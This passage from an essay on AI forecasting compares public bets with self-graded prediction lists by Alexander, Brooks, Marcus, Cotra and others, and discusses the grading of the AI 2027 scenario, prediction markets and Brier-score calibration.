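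Alexander wondered whether such a year was an excuse. If most years are normal and a few are very strange, a forecaster who is calibrated in the long run should look slightly underconfident in normal years and badly overconfident in strange ones. The argument is sound, but it means that even with a list of 100 forecasts, it may take many years to tell whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

He seems to have stopped publishing yearly lists after 2021. His blog has since run forecasting contests for readers, and a participant in the 2022 contest asked him to bring back the calibration graphs. His longer-range predictions do cover AI. In 2018 he gave an 80% chance that people could hail a self-driving car in at least one American city by 2023, and a 10% chance that self-driving trucks would have replaced 5% of truck drivers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2018 Predictions For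 2023*. Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023) notes that he then made a new set for 2028, which is still outstanding.

Brooks uses dates instead of probabilities. He predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" one year, "by" another, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. Nobody can check his calibration, because a date he feels sure of looks the same as one he thinks slightly more likely than not. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks retired his original tables with 19 predictions still undecided. He will keep writing yearly updates, and has added five predictions about the next decade, including one on language models.

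In the same post he ruled on seven predictions before their dates. One was that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He made the test harder for himself by relaxing his definition to include Waymo's cars, which sometimes get help from remote staff, and still concluded that he was right. But he also said events had guaranteed that his prediction about space tourism would be correct, then admitted a few paragraphs later that he had been too optimistic. He had predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would take off more than once a week by 2026, and they won't. An opponent with money at stake would have objected to his calling that prediction correct.

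Marcus makes yearly predictions, almost entirely about AI, without giving probabilities. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he reports that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were right. For example, he judged that no system had solved more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage, and that perhaps none had solved any. Some of his predictions for 2026 are easy to check, such as his prediction that nobody will build AGI that year, but others are much harder. He wrote that people will come to see 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fall, so a year of rising valuations wouldn't prove him wrong.

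### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a story, and every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Counting right and wrong details would therefore be a poor test of the forecast.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead compares the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the project published the scenario in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached it around October, which took about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a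 test of programming ability, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best actual score was 74.5%.

The team's overall estimate was 65% of the predicted pace, which it reached by grouping the predictions into categories and averaging those. A simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%, which shows how much a grade can depend on the method. The team preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than measures of what AI can do. This choice doesn't seem self-serving, because it made the forecast look less accurate.

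Two other grades depend on the team's own corrections. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error, and compared with a typical run of the underlying model, progress was slightly ahead of schedule. The team had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. In a comment at Second Thoughts, a team member explained that the low grade for this prediction came mostly from correcting that estimate rather than from slow progress since.

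The team also used the grades to revise its forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, with an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their timelines had shortened slightly again. Grading the predictions gives an estimate of how far off the forecast was, whereas a bet would have shown only whether a threshold had been reached.

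The project has been less strict about Kokotajlo's earlier work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast "got it all right", before listing several exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected AI to start beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, for example, but it did so in 2022. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo on the new scenario, so he wasn't an independent judge.

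### Lists for 2026

Cotra has made some of the most specific forecasts for 2026. Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December is $110 billion, and she gives a 60% chance that it falls between $60 billion and $300 billion. She lists five tasks that she expects AI to be able to do by the end of the year and five that she expects it won't, and is about 80% confident in each. She also gives a 10% chance that AI almost fully automates AI research, and a 0.5% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

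Among other things, she doubted that AI could write a paper from scratch that a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. OpenAI's manuscripts from October suggest she was wrong, which would add 0.64 to the total before averaging. But one error wouldn't show that she was overconfident, because a forecaster who is 80% sure of each of five claims should expect to get one wrong.

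*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives probabilities for more than 30 claims, many adapted from Manifold questions. Only three of the claims have deadlines in 2026, and some concern the 2050s, so readers won't be able to judge the whole list for decades.

Sceptics outside the roster have published lists too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) says he was looking forward to gloating when *AI 2027* failed, but realised that it wouldn't count unless he had registered his own predictions. He gives no probabilities, and some of his wording would make a bet hard to settle. For example, he predicts that AI won't make important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", so he could dismiss a breakthrough as accidental.

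### Markets that track the bets

Prediction markets and forecasting sites let outsiders estimate who will win a bet. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. These seem to be the latest odds on record, and they predate the mathematical results of 2026. At 17%, Brundage's expected result in dollars would have been

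0.17 × 2,000 − 0.83 × 20,000 = −16,260.

The same page shows a 96% chance that at least three of the achievements Marcus proposed would happen before 2030. These appear to be the five in his 2022 challenge to Musk. If so, the forecasters thought Musk would probably have won that bet, even though they expected Marcus to beat Brundage. The estimates are compatible because Brundage needs eight tasks out of ten, and two years sooner.

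Marcus also has a bet with Nathan Young about whether Waymo or Tesla will make more progress with driverless taxis. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) gave Marcus about a 66% chance and Young 27%, with the rest on other outcomes, but only eight people had forecast. The count excludes this bet because no published stakes or terms are on record.

Other markets let traders bet on the listed predictions. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* covers nine of Marcus's longer-range predictions. In March 2026 traders gave a 90% chance to his claim that some occupations would have disappeared by 2029, but only 32% to his claim that tall humanoid home robots would still be demonstrations. The market's creator plans to judge the results by general consensus and objects to people scoring their own predictions. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will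 be right by Late 2026* covers the AI 2027 scenario, and traders gave the scenario's revenue forecast a 70% chance that month.

A market adds the opinions of people with no personal interest in the dispute, and its odds can change as news arrives. It can still be badly wrong, as Metaculus forecasters were about Alexander's image bet in 2023. More importantly, the traders' odds are no evidence of what the bettors believed. Brundage risks $20,000, while a stranger on Metaculus who agrees with him risks only a few points.

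### Which is better evidence?

| | Bet | List |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of being wrong | Money or a donation, and some embarrassment | Embarrassment, if anyone checks |
| Who sets the terms | Both sides | The forecaster |
| Who grades it | A judge, official figures or one of the bettors | Usually the forecaster |
| Number of results | One | From a few to about 100 a year |
| Has an opponent agreed that the question captures the dispute? | At least enough to bet on it | No |

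As a test of forecasting skill, a list has an obvious advantage because a single bet gives a single result. Suppose one forecaster gets 80% of a certain kind of question right and another gets 60%. If we don't know which of them we are watching, one correct answer favours the better forecaster by only four to three. Getting 16 right out of 20 favours the better one by

(0.8/0.6)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.4)⁴ ≈ 6.2,

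or about six to one, if the questions are independent. Few people could find 20 opponents for 20 bets on AI, but anyone can write 20 forecasts in an afternoon. Even Caplan, who has little patience with people who won't bet, admired Alexander's lists. In a post at Econlib (2017), he wrote that such scrupulous rationality "does approach the divine".

The main objection to prediction lists is that forecasters choose their own questions. Someone with 100 forecasts and a Brier score of 0.22 could add 100 near-certainties at 99%, and if all of them came true the score would fall to 0.11 without any improvement in judgement. Alexander's 2021 list included a 70% chance that he would publish his scores by March and a 90% chance that he would review a particular book. A sensible person would not bet against him on either, because he could decide the outcome. The AI Futures Project admitted that one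 of its correct predictions was easy because it had already come true when the project published the scenario.

People who publish prediction lists also grade their own predictions, and vague questions leave them a lot of discretion over the result. Readers of *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, a LessWrong post on Alexander's list, argued over whether a new COVID-19 variant had made every existing vaccine less than 50% effective. The answer depended on whether Alexander meant protection against infection or against death, and whether a booster counted as an existing vaccine. Two bettors would have had a reason to agree on these definitions before they bet.

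Outsiders can make predictions more precise or score them after publication. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives the company some credit for this but criticises the prediction as too vague. It proposes a more precise version and gives it a chance of around 6%. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) scores the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027. It does not count AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because revenue was still behind his forecast.

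A better solution is to have someone else write the questions and mark the answers. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, did this for 421 people at the end of 2024. Cotra came third. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue, at $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in several areas. It did so in three areas, to which the median forecasts had given chances of 60%, 30% and 65%. The Brier score for those forecasts is

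(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225)/3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but this suggests that people who could predict test scores had more trouble with decisions about risk.

Having people forecast the same questions may not test their underlying disagreement well. People who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well in the survey as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what those scores imply. A year of excellent benchmark forecasts might do nothing to resolve their disagreement.

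Negotiating a bet gives each side a chance to reject a question like that. This safeguard is imperfect. Barnett's bet on test scores missed the economic effects he cared about, but he and his opponents had accepted the test in advance. Nobody who disagrees with Marcus has accepted his 17 predictions as a fair summary of their dispute.

Lists can also lead to bets, because a challenger can use a published probability to decide what odds to offer. Someone who sees a 2% chance that AI will almost fully automate AI research in 2026 could offer Cotra $15 to her $1. She would break even at a probability of about 6%, which is between their two estimates, so both would expect to gain. A reader did offer to bet her up to $10,000 against fast progress in AI. There is no record of a reply.

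### How many on the roster do each

Counting the AI Futures Project's predictions and bets as Kokotajlo's, four of the twenty have published a series of predictions and marked the results, and eight have an agreed bet. Alexander, Marcus and Kokotajlo have done both. Brooks, the fourth with a list, has no known bet, so he is the only one for whom a list may have been a substitute for betting.

The other eleven have neither on record, though some have made individual forecasts. Christiano gave probabilities in his argument with Yudkowsky. Ren and Khoja cite a prediction from AI Snake Oil, the name Narayanan and his co-author write under, that AI won't beat most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events for at least a decade. Ren and Khoja gave a 60% chance that it would do so by the end of November 2026. The two sides clearly disagreed and the deadline was near, but there is no sign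 that either proposed a bet.
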